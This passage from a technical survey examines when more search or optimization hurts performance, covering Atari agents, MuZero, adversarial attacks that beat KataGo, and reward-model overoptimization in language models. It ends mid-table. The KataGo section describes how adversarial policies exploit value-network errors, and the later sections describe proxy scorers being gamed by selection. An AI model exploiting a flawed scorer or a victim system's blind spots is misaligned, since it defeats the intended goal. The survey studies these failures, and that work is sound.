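Many systems use search during training as well. They plan with their current leaf values, use the results to improve those values, and repeat. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze such a loop when each round of updating adds an error of up to v to the values, and each search falls short of the best plan by up to d. In the long run, the loss is at most

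$$\frac{2g^h v + d}{(1-g)(1-g^h)}$$

With g = 0.9, v = 0.5 and a perfect search, the bound falls from 90 when planning one step ahead to 5.4 at ten steps and 0.05 at fifty. An imperfect search adds a term that levels off at d/(1 − g) as the number of steps grows.

An experiment tested the loop on a grid world with a reward of 1 in one random square and small random rewards elsewhere. The planner had an exact model of the grid, but the experimenters added random noise of up to 0.3 to its value estimates in every round. Every planner had the same budget of four million simulator calls, so those that looked further ahead got fewer rounds of training, but they still ended up closer to the optimum. This supports the theory for value errors, but the experiment did not include a flawed reward.

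The benefit of planning further ahead depends on how the system uses its search results in training. One natural method uses the search to choose actions but discards the improved value estimates that the search computes. Efroni and colleagues construct a case where a round of this method moves the estimates further from the true values, even without noise. They suggest that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, could improve by keeping the search's estimates. They do not prove that the method fails to converge overall, and in their noiseless tests it converged, but more slowly.

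### Errors in the model of the world

The analysis so far assumes that the planner has an exact world model, meaning a model of where its actions lead. In practice, the planner often has to learn this model from data, and the model's errors also accumulate with depth. In the bound by Wang and colleagues, these errors are multiplied by the same factor as reward errors, (1 − g^h)/(1 − g). If a planner gets worse as it looks further ahead, the cause may therefore be the world model rather than the goal.

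Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied this effect in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* by separating two discount factors. One is part of the task and is used to evaluate the agent's performance. The planner uses the other, and lowering it makes the planner give less weight to later rewards. A discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of roughly 100 steps, and 0.9 to roughly 10.

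Their bound on the loss has two parts. The first covers the loss from planning over a shorter horizon than the task requires, and it is zero when the planner's discount factor, γ, equals the task's. The second covers the loss from planning with a model estimated from n samples of each action in each state. It grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − γ)² and shrinks as 1/√n. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore multiplies the second part by at least 100, and offsetting that would take at least 10,000 times as much data. The bound is lowest at some intermediate horizon, which lengthens with more data.

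Jiang and colleagues explain the effect as overfitting. If the planner maximizes only the next reward, its best policy doesn't depend on where actions lead, so errors in the world model can't affect its choice. As the horizon lengthens, more policies could be optimal under some world model. In a problem with ten states and two actions, the number of candidates grows from one to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. With more policies to choose from, the planner is more likely to pick one that looks good only because of quirks in the data.

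They confirmed the prediction on 1,000 random problems of that size, with a task discount factor of 0.99. As the planner's horizon lengthened, its policy kept improving according to the estimated model, but in the real environment it improved at first and then got worse. The most useful horizon grew with the number of samples. This decline looks just like overoptimization, but a flawed goal could not have caused it, because the planner knew the true reward function.

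A planner can use different horizons in different states. The method in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) learns how much model error builds up around each state and plans further ahead only where the model is reliable. It learned good policies more efficiently than the comparison methods. If a similar adjustment removed a system's decline in performance, that would suggest that errors in the world model had caused it.

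### Worse decisions with an exact goal

Deeper search can also lead to worse decisions even when the planner's goal and model are both exact. This can happen when an agent carries out only part of a far-sighted plan. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018) illustrate this with a tightrope in *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. A hesitant agent never steps onto the rope and earns nothing. A confident agent crosses it and collects a reward. An agent that mixes the two policies may step onto the rope, hesitate, and fall, ending up worse off than if it had stayed away.

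Every partial move from a policy toward a one-step plan based on exact values is an improvement. When the plan looks a fixed number of steps further, only a complete switch to it guarantees improvement. This matters in practice because learning algorithms often change their policies in small steps.

The best-known example of planning further ahead and choosing worse moves comes from game-playing programs. Most of them use minimax search, which assumes that each player will choose the best move available. The program judges the positions at the end of its lookahead and works backward, taking the best value on its own turns and the worst on its opponent's. In the early 1980s, Beal, Nau and Pearl discovered artificial games in which deeper minimax searches chose worse moves. Researchers call this lookahead pathology. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022)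 reviews its history.

A simple game shows how it can happen. There are two moves in every position, and a player in a winning position always has exactly one winning move. The program classifies each position at the end of its lookahead as won or lost, and is wrong 10% of the time, independently for each position. A lost position then looks won if either of the two positions it leads to looks good, which happens 19% of the time. Some errors cancel on the way back up the tree, but more build up than cancel:

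| Moves looked ahead | Chance of choosing the winning move |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 53% |

When it searches ten moves ahead, the program does little better than flipping a coin. The lookahead bound allows this because the game has no discounting (g = 1), so the limit on the leaf-value error stays the same at every depth. As depth increases, minimax selects among more misjudged positions, which is another form of the winner's curse.

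Real games rarely behave this way. As Nguyen and Ramanujan recount, a 2010 study by Nau and others found that the pathology is worst when players have many moves available, when neighboring positions have largely unrelated values, and when the program's evaluation can take only a few distinct values. In a real game, a player with a large advantage usually still has one after the next few moves. A program can therefore judge a position partly from its neighbors, and a single misjudged position is less likely to mislead it. Nau and colleagues did find pathology in certain parts of chess and in variants of Kalah, a game of moving seeds between pits.

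### Pathology in Monte Carlo tree search

Modern game-playing systems often use Monte Carlo tree search, which gradually builds a search tree by simulating many lines of play. Each simulation favors moves that have done well so far but also tries rarely visited ones, and an exploration constant sets the balance. The search scores each move by the average result of the simulations that passed through it, unlike minimax, which keeps only the best or worst result.

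Nguyen and Ramanujan tested whether this method could also get worse with more search. They generated games in which a player in a winning position always has at least one winning move, and each of the other moves loses with a fixed probability, the "critical rate". At a critical rate of 1, every move but one loses. They made the program's evaluations realistic by drawing them from the distribution of scores that Stockfish, a strong chess engine, gave to won and lost chess positions.

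Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games for each combination of settings and gave the search between 10 and 100,000 simulations. At a critical rate of 1, larger budgets led to worse decisions under every setting they tried. At 0.9, the problem appeared mostly when there were many possible moves and the search explored heavily. At 0.5, it was almost absent. They also estimated critical rates in chess and found rates above 0.9 in 40–50% of the positions they sampled. Real positions are related in ways that the artificial games leave out, so this doesn't show that more search leads to worse decisions in chess. They leave open whether the pathology occurs in real applications.

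They also prove that the problem can occur even when the program evaluates every position perfectly. If the critical rate is 1 and the exploration constant is large enough, the search spreads its simulations evenly over the tree instead of concentrating on good moves, so each move's score reflects the average position after it. In a game with two moves per position, about two thirds of the distant positions where it is the player's turn are wins, whether the player's first move was good or bad. As the tree grows, the averages for the two moves become nearly identical, so the choice between them approaches a guess. The proof requires an extremely high exploration constant, about 8,500 for a search of 1,000 positions, but in the experiments the problem appeared at much lower values.

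Minimax fails because of errors in the leaf values, and with perfect evaluations it would always choose correctly. Monte Carlo tree search can fail this way even without such errors, because of how it combines its results. It had little trouble with the older artificial games, so a game that makes one search method fail may not affect another. Nguyen and Ramanujan advise anyone who uses tree search to plot decision quality against search budget in their own application before relying on it.

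## Game-playing agents given more or less search

Several research groups have varied how much trained game-playing agents search before each move while keeping their weights fixed. The main experiments date from 2020 to 2024 and use agents that are now old, but they show directly how learned errors behave when the search budget changes. The games score every outcome exactly, so the errors are mostly in the agents' leaf values or in their learned models of the game. According to the theory, searching deep enough should help when leaf values are the main problem. Some agents did improve with more search, but others played worse as soon as they searched at all.

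### Atari agents that looked one step ahead

In *Improve Agents without Retraining*, Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021) used publicly available agents that play Atari video games. The agents had been trained on 50 million frames with Rainbow, a method that estimates the total future reward of each possible action, and they scored above human level. Without search, such an agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

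Hallak and colleagues added a search that the agents had never used in training. It compared every possible sequence of actions up to a fixed depth, taking the rewards from an exact simulator of the game and the value of each sequence's final state from the agent's own estimates. Depth 0 was the original agent, and the deepest search looked four actions ahead. In Frostbite, which has 18 possible actions, the deepest search compared 104,976 sequences per decision. The team ran 200 games at each depth.

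The simulator made no mistakes, so the searching agents had strictly more information than the original ones. Yet search often lowered their scores, in some cases to the level of random play. Scores fell most at depth 1, and Frostbite was the game with the largest drop.

In one frame from Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play, the ball was falling and the paddle needed to move left. The original agent rated that action highest. A one-step search instead compared the values of the four positions that the four actions led to. The position after moving left had the lowest value, so the search moved right. That low value was reasonable, because the agent was about to lose. The other three values were too high because the trained agent almost always moved left in such situations and had rarely seen what happened after any other action.

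Two measurements support this explanation. The first is the Bellman error, which is the difference between an action's estimated value and the estimate one step later, including the reward earned in between. A large error means that at least one of the estimates is wrong. In Breakout, the average error was 1.5 times as large for actions the original agent didn't choose as for those it did, and in Frostbite it was twice as large. The second is the rate at which the one-step search chose the same action as the original agent, which was 18% of states in Breakout and 1.96% in Frostbite. Random choice would have matched the agent more often, in about 25% and 5.6% of states, so the search tended to avoid the agent's usual actions.

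### Why rarely tried actions look better

Hallak and colleagues explain the decline as a winner's curse in which some options are noisier than others. In their model, each leaf value equals the true value plus normally distributed noise. The noise's standard deviation is σ_o if the sequence starts with the original agent's choice, and a larger σ_e if it starts with any other action. The model also assumes the worst case, in which rewards collected along the way don't help tell good actions from bad.

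Suppose that all four actions in Breakout are equally good, and that the noise in the value estimates is 1.5 times as large for the other three actions (σ_e) as for the agent's usual action (σ_o), matching the measured ratio of Bellman errors. A one-step search would then choose the usual action only about 20% of the time, close to the 18% that Hallak and colleagues measured. The same calculation for Frostbite, with 18 actions and a ratio of 2, gives 0.5%. That is lower than the measured 1.96%, but both are well below the 5.6% expected by chance. Uneven noise could therefore account for most of the disagreement between the search and the agent's usual choice, even if the value estimates are right on average.

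In deeper searches, each first action has many leaves under it, and the search takes the best of them. This inflates the score of every action, but it inflates the unfamiliar ones more. With A possible actions and discount factor g, the expected unfair advantage of the unfamiliar actions at depth d is approximately

$$g^d\,\Bigl[\,\sigma_e\bigl(\sqrt{2d\log A}-\tfrac{1}{2}\bigr)\;-\;\sigma_o\bigl(\sqrt{2(d-1)\log A}-\tfrac{1}{2}\bigr)\Bigr]$$

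The term in brackets grows roughly with the square root of the depth, because a deeper search chooses among a larger number of noisy leaves. The factor g^d shrinks exponentially, so at great depth it outweighs this growth and the advantage disappears.

The proposed remedy is to subtract this advantage from the score of every action except the one the original agent would have taken. The search then departs from that action only if another scores higher by more than noise would explain. The correction requires estimates of σ_o and σ_e, which Hallak and colleagues get from the Bellman errors at the first step of the search, with no extra computation.

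With the correction, the same agents, using the same simulator, scored higher with deeper search in every game tested. A one-step search already beat the original agent, and a four-step search often more than doubled its score. In BeamRider the improvement was about fivefold. Only Asteroids didn't need the correction, since plain search did just as well there. Hallak and colleagues also multiplied the correction by a constant they had tuned, so some of the gain may come from tuning. Still, the value estimates contained enough information to support much better play, which plain search had wasted by taking the highest score at face value.

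The worst drop in this study came from the weakest search, and the predicted bias eventually vanishes as the search gets deeper, so the results don't show that harm grows steadily with search. The formula does not fully explain the pattern, because with a common discount factor of 0.99, the predicted advantage keeps growing until a depth of about 50, far beyond the four steps tested. Hallak and colleagues also point to a bound on the chance of choosing a wrong action. The bound falls with depth, but it applies only to the corrected search. A simpler explanation for the drop at depth 1 is that deeper searches count more real rewards, a benefit the model leaves out.

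### MuZero with more simulations than in training

The Atari search used an exact simulator, but MuZero, a program from DeepMind, has to learn how its games work. It encodes the current situation as a list of numbers called a hidden state, and learns to predict how each action changes that state and what reward follows. It also learns a value for each state and a "policy prior", an estimate of which actions are promising. The prior guides which actions a Monte Carlo tree search simulates. MuZero searches throughout its training, so its value estimates develop alongside the search.

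Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, Sokoban, 9x9 Go and simulated robots. In the seven tasks other than Go, they then varied the number of simulations per move without further training. The agents had trained with 10 simulations per move in Minipacman (a small version of Ms. Pacman), 25 in Sokoban and 50 in the other tasks. Searching with these budgets was better than not searching, by a median of 7.4 percentage points. With 625 simulations, performance was a median of 4.7 points lower than at the training budget. More simulations slightly improved performance in Sokoban and Acrobot (swinging up a jointed pendulum), worsened it in Minipacman, and had no clear effect in the other tasks.

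Hamrick and colleagues suggest that errors in the learned model may have accumulated over longer simulations. To test this, they replaced the learned model with the real simulator. More simulations then tended to help in every task except the Atari game Hero, and the score in Ms. Pacman more than doubled at 625 simulations. But the median gain was only about two points, and part of the Ms. Pacman gain may come from information a normal player lacks, such as when the ghosts will become dangerous again. Model errors therefore explain some of the decline, but removing them didn't make extra search very useful.

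Hamrick and colleagues exposed errors in the value estimates by replacing Monte Carlo tree search with breadth-first search, which tries all actions without using the policy prior. Performance collapsed with any amount of search, even in the exact simulator, where the value function was the only learned part still in use. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations amount to trying each action once and choosing the one with the highest value. The agent did much worse that way than by following its policy prior without searching. This closely resembles the one-step failure in Atari, and Hamrick and colleagues give a similar explanation, that value errors are larger for actions the agent rarely takes.

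Too much search also hurt Minipacman agents that were trained on 5 to 100 mazes and then tested in new ones. When the agents searched with a learned model of the game, more search helped slightly up to 125 simulations, after which scores fell sharply. With the exact simulator, scores did not start to fall until 3,125 simulations. That they fell at all suggests that errors in the value function and policy prior eventually made the search worse too.

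### Search beyond familiar moves

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) later examined where MuZero's predictions fail. The team trained 20 or 30 agents on each of three tasks: Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), Lunar Lander and Breakout. For sampled situations, they listed every sequence of four or eight actions and compared MuZero's predicted reward with the reward the sequence earned. Predictions were least accurate for the sequences the agent was least likely to choose. Even for the agent's own behavior, errors grew as the predictions reached further ahead.

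He and colleagues then tested how these errors affect planning. They removed the value network and estimated leaf values by playing random actions inside the learned model, so that any failure would come from the model. They also compared searches guided by the policy prior with "free" searches that gave every action equal weight. Free search with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout and had limited success in Cart Pole. Guided search with the learned model beat the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than guided search with an exact model did. In Breakout, it never beat the prior.

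The policy prior is meant to save computation by directing the search toward good moves. He and colleagues found that it also keeps the search among moves the model predicts well. In Cart Pole, simulated paths under the prior had smaller prediction errors than those under free search. A search that stays close to familiar behavior is thus less exposed to the model's errors. The correction in the Atari experiments similarly penalized departures from the original agent's choices.

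MuZero comes closer than the Atari agents to having a flawed goal, since it plans with rewards that it predicts itself. But it predicts them from a hidden state that it also has to update correctly after each simulated action. An overestimated reward may come from an error in valuing the outcome or an error in predicting which outcome follows. The experiments by He and colleagues do not separate these two causes.

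Search can still work well despite prediction errors if the errors cancel out. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero on 9x9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, using 16 or 18 simulations per move. They then tested it with up to thousands of simulations per move. More simulations improved play in Go and Gomoku, made no difference in Pong, where the agent already scored close to the maximum, and eventually lowered scores in Breakout and Ms. Pacman.

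Because Monte Carlo tree search averages many predicted values, Guei and colleagues measured how averaging affects the error. In Go, single predictions got worse the further ahead they reached, but averages over 15 or 30 steps were much more accurate because overestimates and underestimates largely canceled. In Pong, averaging made little difference because the errors tended to go in the same direction, but they stayed within a narrow range. Averaging was useful here, although it caused trouble in Nguyen and Ramanujan's artificial games. The lack of averaging also helps explain why the exhaustive Atari search was so vulnerable. That search scored each action by its single best leaf, so it picked out the largest overestimates.

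Guei and colleagues suspect that accumulated value errors caused the decline in Breakout and Ms. Pacman, but they did not run the averaging test on those games. Their argument that averaging compensates for value errors in the search also assumes that the average error shrinks as predictions accumulate. Averaging would not shrink an error that consistently favors the same kind of outcome, and an approximately aligned system could easily have such errors.

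### Search used during training

Search during training can also affect what an agent learns, so its effects should be kept separate from those of search at test time. Hamrick and colleagues separated the two by switching off parts of MuZero's search. They scored agents on a scale where an untrained agent gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%. A version that looked one step ahead to learn, and did no other search, reached a median of 46.7%. A version that used full search during training but none at test time reached a median of 90.3%. Test-time search added the remaining 9.7 points, although it was crucial in Acrobot and Go.

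Searching only two steps ahead during training was enough to learn reasonably strong play, even in Sokoban and Go. More simulations during training generally produced better agents, but too many made them worse in several tasks. Unlike the decline at 625 test-time simulations, this one occurs across agents with different weights, because search during training changes both the data an agent collects and the targets it learns from. The comparison therefore cannot show how one fixed set of errors responds to more search.

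Hallak and colleagues also trained new Atari agents that searched from the beginning. They used DQN, a simpler method than Rainbow, with the same plain search that had harmed the finished Rainbow agents and without any correction. Each agent trained for two days on identical hardware:

| Game | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asteroids | 2,093 | 2,613 | 4,794 | 17,929 |
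| Breakout | 385 | 581 | 420 | 620 |
| Ms. Pacman | 1,644 | 2,923 | 3,498 | 4,021 |
| Space Invaders | 675 | 1,602 | 2,132 | 2,550 |
| Video Pinball | 229,129 | 244,052 | 442,347 | 345,742 |

In every game, the agents that looked four steps ahead beat those that looked one step ahead, even though deeper searches are slower and left time for far fewer frames of experience. This is probably because an agent trained with search keeps visiting the positions its search leads to, so training can correct the values there. Training could not make these corrections for the Rainbow agents, because search was added only after their training had ended.

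These experiments also tested a suggestion by Efroni and colleagues that training should keep the improved value estimates computed during search. Keeping them helped in many cases but not all. In Space Invaders at depth 4 it raised the score from 1,452 to 2,550, while in Asteroids it lowered the score from 17,929 to 15,434.

A system that learned its goal while searching would probably resemble these agents more than the Rainbow agents with search added later, because training could have corrected the errors exposed by the amount of search used in training. Much more search after training could still expose errors that training never corrected, as MuZero's results at 625 simulations suggest.

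### Attacks on a superhuman Go program

Average performance reveals little about rare but serious errors, such as the overrated option in the earlier best-of-n example, but an opponent can look for them deliberately. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) looked for such errors in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a Monte Carlo tree search that follows the exact rules of Go. Its search budget is the number of positions it examines per move, called visits.

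The researchers trained a program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. They could query KataGo's network but not see its weights. Their first attack got KataGo to pass when it would lose if the game ended, and the attacking program then passed too, which ended the game. After blocking this trick, they trained a second attack that gets KataGo to build a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often dropped only one move before the capture. Human amateurs could beat the attacking programs.

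More search protected KataGo much better against the passing attack than against the ring attack. The passing attack won all 160 test games when KataGo did not search, but only 15% when KataGo used eight visits. A version that modeled KataGo's search exactly won 88% at eight visits and 8% at sixteen. The ring attack won every game against KataGo without search and 97% at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is already much stronger than any human. In tests of only 50 games each, it still won 82% at one million visits and 72% at ten million, a search that takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

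KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked these improved versions. They also built defenses of their own, including a version of KataGo that went through nine rounds of training against new attackers. New attacks beat all of the defended networks, but some lost much of their strength when KataGo searched more:

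| KataGo version and attack | Attacker's wins, less search | Attacker's wins, more search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2023, ring attack | 65% at 4,096 visits | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024, ring attack | 75% at 4,096 visits | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of defense, final attacker from those rounds | 59% at 4,096 visits | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of defense, separately trained attacker | 81% at 512 visits | 4% at 4,096 visits |

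Tseng and colleagues propose measuring a program's robustness by how quickly extra search raises its win rate against an attacker. Their standard is how quickly extra search helps the program against a copy of itself whose search is held fixed. None of the defended networks came close to that standard against the strongest attacks. Replacing KataGo's type of neural network with a very different one, a vision transformer, didn't remove the weakness either. An attack on that version won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

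Win rates can exaggerate how much search improves KataGo's judgment. Most of the attackers planned as if KataGo did not search, so more search also made KataGo harder for them to predict. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested individual positions, where the attacker's predictions play no role. A Go expert selected ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. Search did improve KataGo's judgment, but in five positions from games it had lost while using one million visits, it did not find the right move even with a billion.

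### How exact rules correct a value network

Suppose an opponent can capture KataGo's ring in seven moves. The value network overvalues KataGo's position now and probably will for most of those moves. Once the ring is gone, the board looks more ordinary and the network correctly gives KataGo a low value. A search that plays out those seven moves under the rules removes the captured stones and reaches this position. The low value there lowers the scores of the moves that led to it, so KataGo can choose a different move. If the search reaches the end of the game, the rules decide the winner and the network's estimate no longer matters.

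In the passing trick, KataGo played without search. After its final move, its network predicted a win by about 135 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by about 86. Two passes in a row end the game, and the rules then determine the exact result. Even a small search can look one move ahead and find that result, so a few visits were enough to defeat most of these attacks.

The ring attack takes longer for search to expose because the number of possible sequences grows rapidly with each move, and the network that misjudges the position also decides which sequences the search examines. An attacker can exploit this by setting traps that take more moves to close. One attacker had trained only against versions of KataGo with up to 256 visits. In its wins against KataGo at 1,600 visits, it captured the ring an average of about 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game.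 A later attacker had trained against versions with up to 131,072 visits, and in its wins against KataGo at ten million visits, the average was about 8.4 moves.

Deeper search can correct leaf-value errors only if it reaches outcomes that the program scores correctly. If KataGo had learned a slightly wrong rule for counting points, searching to the end of the game would leave the mistake in place and help KataGo find better ways to win by the wrong count. The Go experiments support the prediction that deeper search reduces leaf-value errors, but they do not test the prediction that reward errors accumulate.

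## Language and image models searched against a learned scorer

Unlike the winner of a Go game, the helpfulness of a chatbot's reply or the quality of a picture can't be determined by a rule, so when a learned scorer chooses among such outputs, more search never replaces its rating with an exact result. Text and image generators are therefore closer to the case of a flawed goal than game-playing programs are, although the search is still hand-written.

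### A large scorer as the true goal

Testing whether selection does harm requires the true score of whatever the search selects. Human ratings are too expensive for tens of thousands of candidates, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, and defined its score as the true score. The gold model judged 100,000 pairs of replies to everyday instructions, always marking the reply it scored higher as the better one. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these judgments. They then selected replies by a smaller model's score and checked the results with the gold model.

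As selection got stronger, the true score rose and then fell. Simple formulas fit the curves, with d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the unoptimized model:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

R is the gain in true score over the unoptimized model, and α and β are constants fitted to each scorer. Roughly, α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the scorer's errors cancel it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using runs of up to 1,000 candidates, and the formula then correctly predicted the results of a run with 60,000.

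According to the best-of-n formula, the true score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence of the peak. Because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, the decline takes many candidates. For example, if the true score peaked at 19 candidates, it would return to its starting level at about 8,100. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, it returns to that level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

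The true score peaked higher with larger scorers. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with the logarithm of the scorer's parameter count, so the results for a few sizes could predict the peak for another. For reinforcement learning, only β changed much. The effect of data was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, scorers of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data always helped. Using four times as many comparisons improved the true score substantially, but going over the same comparisons four times made no difference, so the scorers lacked information rather than training time.

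The larger model writing the replies did not exploit the scorer's errors any more than the smaller one, at least for the two sizes compared. The 6-billion-parameter model gained less from selection than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and true score was nearly identical.

The exact formulas are less certain than the finding that the true score rises and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to models trained directly on preferences, using GPT-4's judgments as the true score. The formula fit well, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fit about equally well.

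### How much search a scorer's data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model. Every possible response has an independent, normally distributed true score with standard deviation σ. All information about these scores comes from M comparisons between pairs of responses, and only a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. If the selection procedure stays within a KL divergence of K from a policy that ignores the scores, its expected gain in true score is at most

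$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The formula combines two limits. The first, σ√(2K), applies even to a procedure that knows every true score, because excellent responses are rare and concentrating on them uses up the KL budget. The second comes from the M comparisons, which cover at most 2M different responses and don't distinguish any other response from an average one. The procedure can do no better than pick the best of the roughly 2pM relevant responses in the data, and the best of that many normal draws lies about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above the mean.

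Extra search stops helping once the KL divergence K is well above log(pM). For best-of-n, K is about log n − 1, so the useful number of candidates can grow at most in proportion to the number of comparisons, M. It may grow more slowly. Aouad and colleagues construct a set of comparisons that achieves a gain of the same order as the limit, but their construction stops improving when K reaches about log(p√(2M)), so the useful number of candidates grows only with the square root of M. Since p is also unknown in practice, the law describes how the limit scales but doesn't give a number of candidates at which to stop.

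Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold scorer and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as the proxies. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 responses, ran best-of-n at many values of n, and recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy reached.

For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for a line in √M and 57% for a line in M. A line in log M, without the square root, reached 99.0%, so the results for this proxy don't distinguish between the two logarithmic forms. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fit better. When Aouad and colleagues added realistic noise to the judgments, which changed about a third of them, the fit became looser but growth was still roughly logarithmic.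 Either way, gains grow very slowly with more data. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6.

These fits use only the height of each peak. They don't test the advice to stop near K = log(pM), which concerns the peak's position, or show whether the true score falls or levels off afterward. The theory allows both, because it limits only the best possible gain. In the case Aouad and colleagues construct, the true score levels off. There the proxy score of each response is its expected true score given the comparisons, so responses without data count as average. A search that maximizes such a score may stop improving, but it can't make the expected outcome worse. For the true score to fall, as it did for Gao and colleagues, the scorer has to give some responses higher scores than its data justify.

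### Beam search with a noisy scorer

Beam search scores partial answers, unlike best-of-n, which scores finished ones. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which a language model solves a problem in steps. With a beam width of k, the search keeps k partial solutions, extends each in k ways, scores the k² candidates, and keeps the best k.

Their analysis continues the work on the Atari agents, which two of them had led. Suppose one candidate in a pool of n is right and the other n − 1 are wrong. The right one is better by Δ, and the scorer adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every candidate. The highest score among the wrong candidates is then inflated by about σ√(2 log(n − 1)), but the right candidate gets no such bonus on average. Setting the bonus equal to Δ gives what Dalal and colleagues call the largest useful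 pool:

$$\hat n = 1 + \exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

If Δ is 2.33 times σ, the formula gives a pool of 16 and therefore a beam width of 4. The result is very sensitive to this ratio. A ratio of 1 gives a pool of 2.6, which is too small for any beam search, and a ratio of 3 gives a pool of 91 and a width of 9.

In Dalal and colleagues' model, search can still be better than no search beyond this limit, although they expect it to do harm there. The formula only marks the point where the highest-scoring wrong candidate is expected to outscore the right one. With a ratio of 1 and 16 candidates, which is far past the limit, the right candidate has the highest score about 26% of the time, while a random pick would be right only 6% of the time. The chance of success falls as the pool grows, but only because the model assumes exactly one right candidate however large the pool is.

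The experiment used 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including math, medicine and logic. Three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each searched with two scorers. One was a process reward model, trained to judge whether each step of a solution is correct. The other was perplexity, a measure of how predictable the model finds its own text. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly:

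| Model | Step scorer, width 1 | Step scorer, width 4 | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 | 71.7 | 75.1 | 71.3 | 71.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 59.2 | 65.4 | 59.7 | 54.3 |
| Mistral | 42.3 | 51.2 | 42.4 | 38.5 |

With the trained step scorer, wider search improved every model, by up to 8.9 percentage points. With perplexity as the scorer, it made no difference to one model and lowered the other two models' results by 3.9 and 5.4 points. Llama's result at width 4 had a standard error of 3.4 points, so the size of its loss is quite uncertain.

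The results are consistent with the formula but don't test it. Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ or σ, which they say are not directly observable, but inferred from the results that perplexity must have a low ratio and the step scorer a high one. They also tested widths only up to 4, because one subject with one random seed took about a week on a single A100 processor at that width. If the step scorer has a limit beyond which accuracy falls, the experiment did not reach it.

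Dalal and colleagues also examined 25 biology questions where a single sample gave the right answer and the wide search gave a wrong one. The wrong answers consistently had better perplexity scores. This is weak evidence for their explanation, since searching for better scores would tend to produce this pattern with any imperfect scorer. Their more useful finding is that the top two candidates had nearly equal scores in 44% of the biology selections, so the scorer barely distinguished between them.

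The two scorers also correspond to different kinds of misalignment. The step scorer was trained to judge correctness and does so imperfectly, as in approximate alignment. Perplexity measures something else that often accompanies correctness, as in proxy alignment. In this experiment, wider search did harm only when perplexity was the scorer.

### The top of the ranking

As n increases, best-of-n depends more and more on the few candidates that the scorer ranks highest. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, turn this into a test of the scorer. Let u be a candidate's position in the ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and let Q(u) be the average true score of candidates at that position. The expected true score of the winner is

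$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n\,u^{\,n-1}\, du$$

With 64 candidates, nearly half the weight in this average falls on the top 1% of the ranking. Gui and colleagues call Q's behavior in this region "tail calibration".

They prove that V can't have more turning points than Q. If a higher rank always means an equal or better true score on average, adding candidates never hurts. If Q rises and then falls near the top, V may do the same. Independent normal errors never make Q fall, so the noise that Dalal and colleagues assume can't by itself explain why perplexity made answers worse. Another kind of error must be involved, such as high scores for predictable but wrong steps.

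Gui and colleagues applied the test to a public collection of language-model answers, with 32 answers per question. They combined 13 reward models with five tasks, covering math, science, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. The true score was whether the answer was correct. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of the ranking was at least as accurate as the average answer. The other six were all in programming. Four of those showed clear harm:

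| Reward model | Best number of candidates | Accuracy lost by 32 candidates, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
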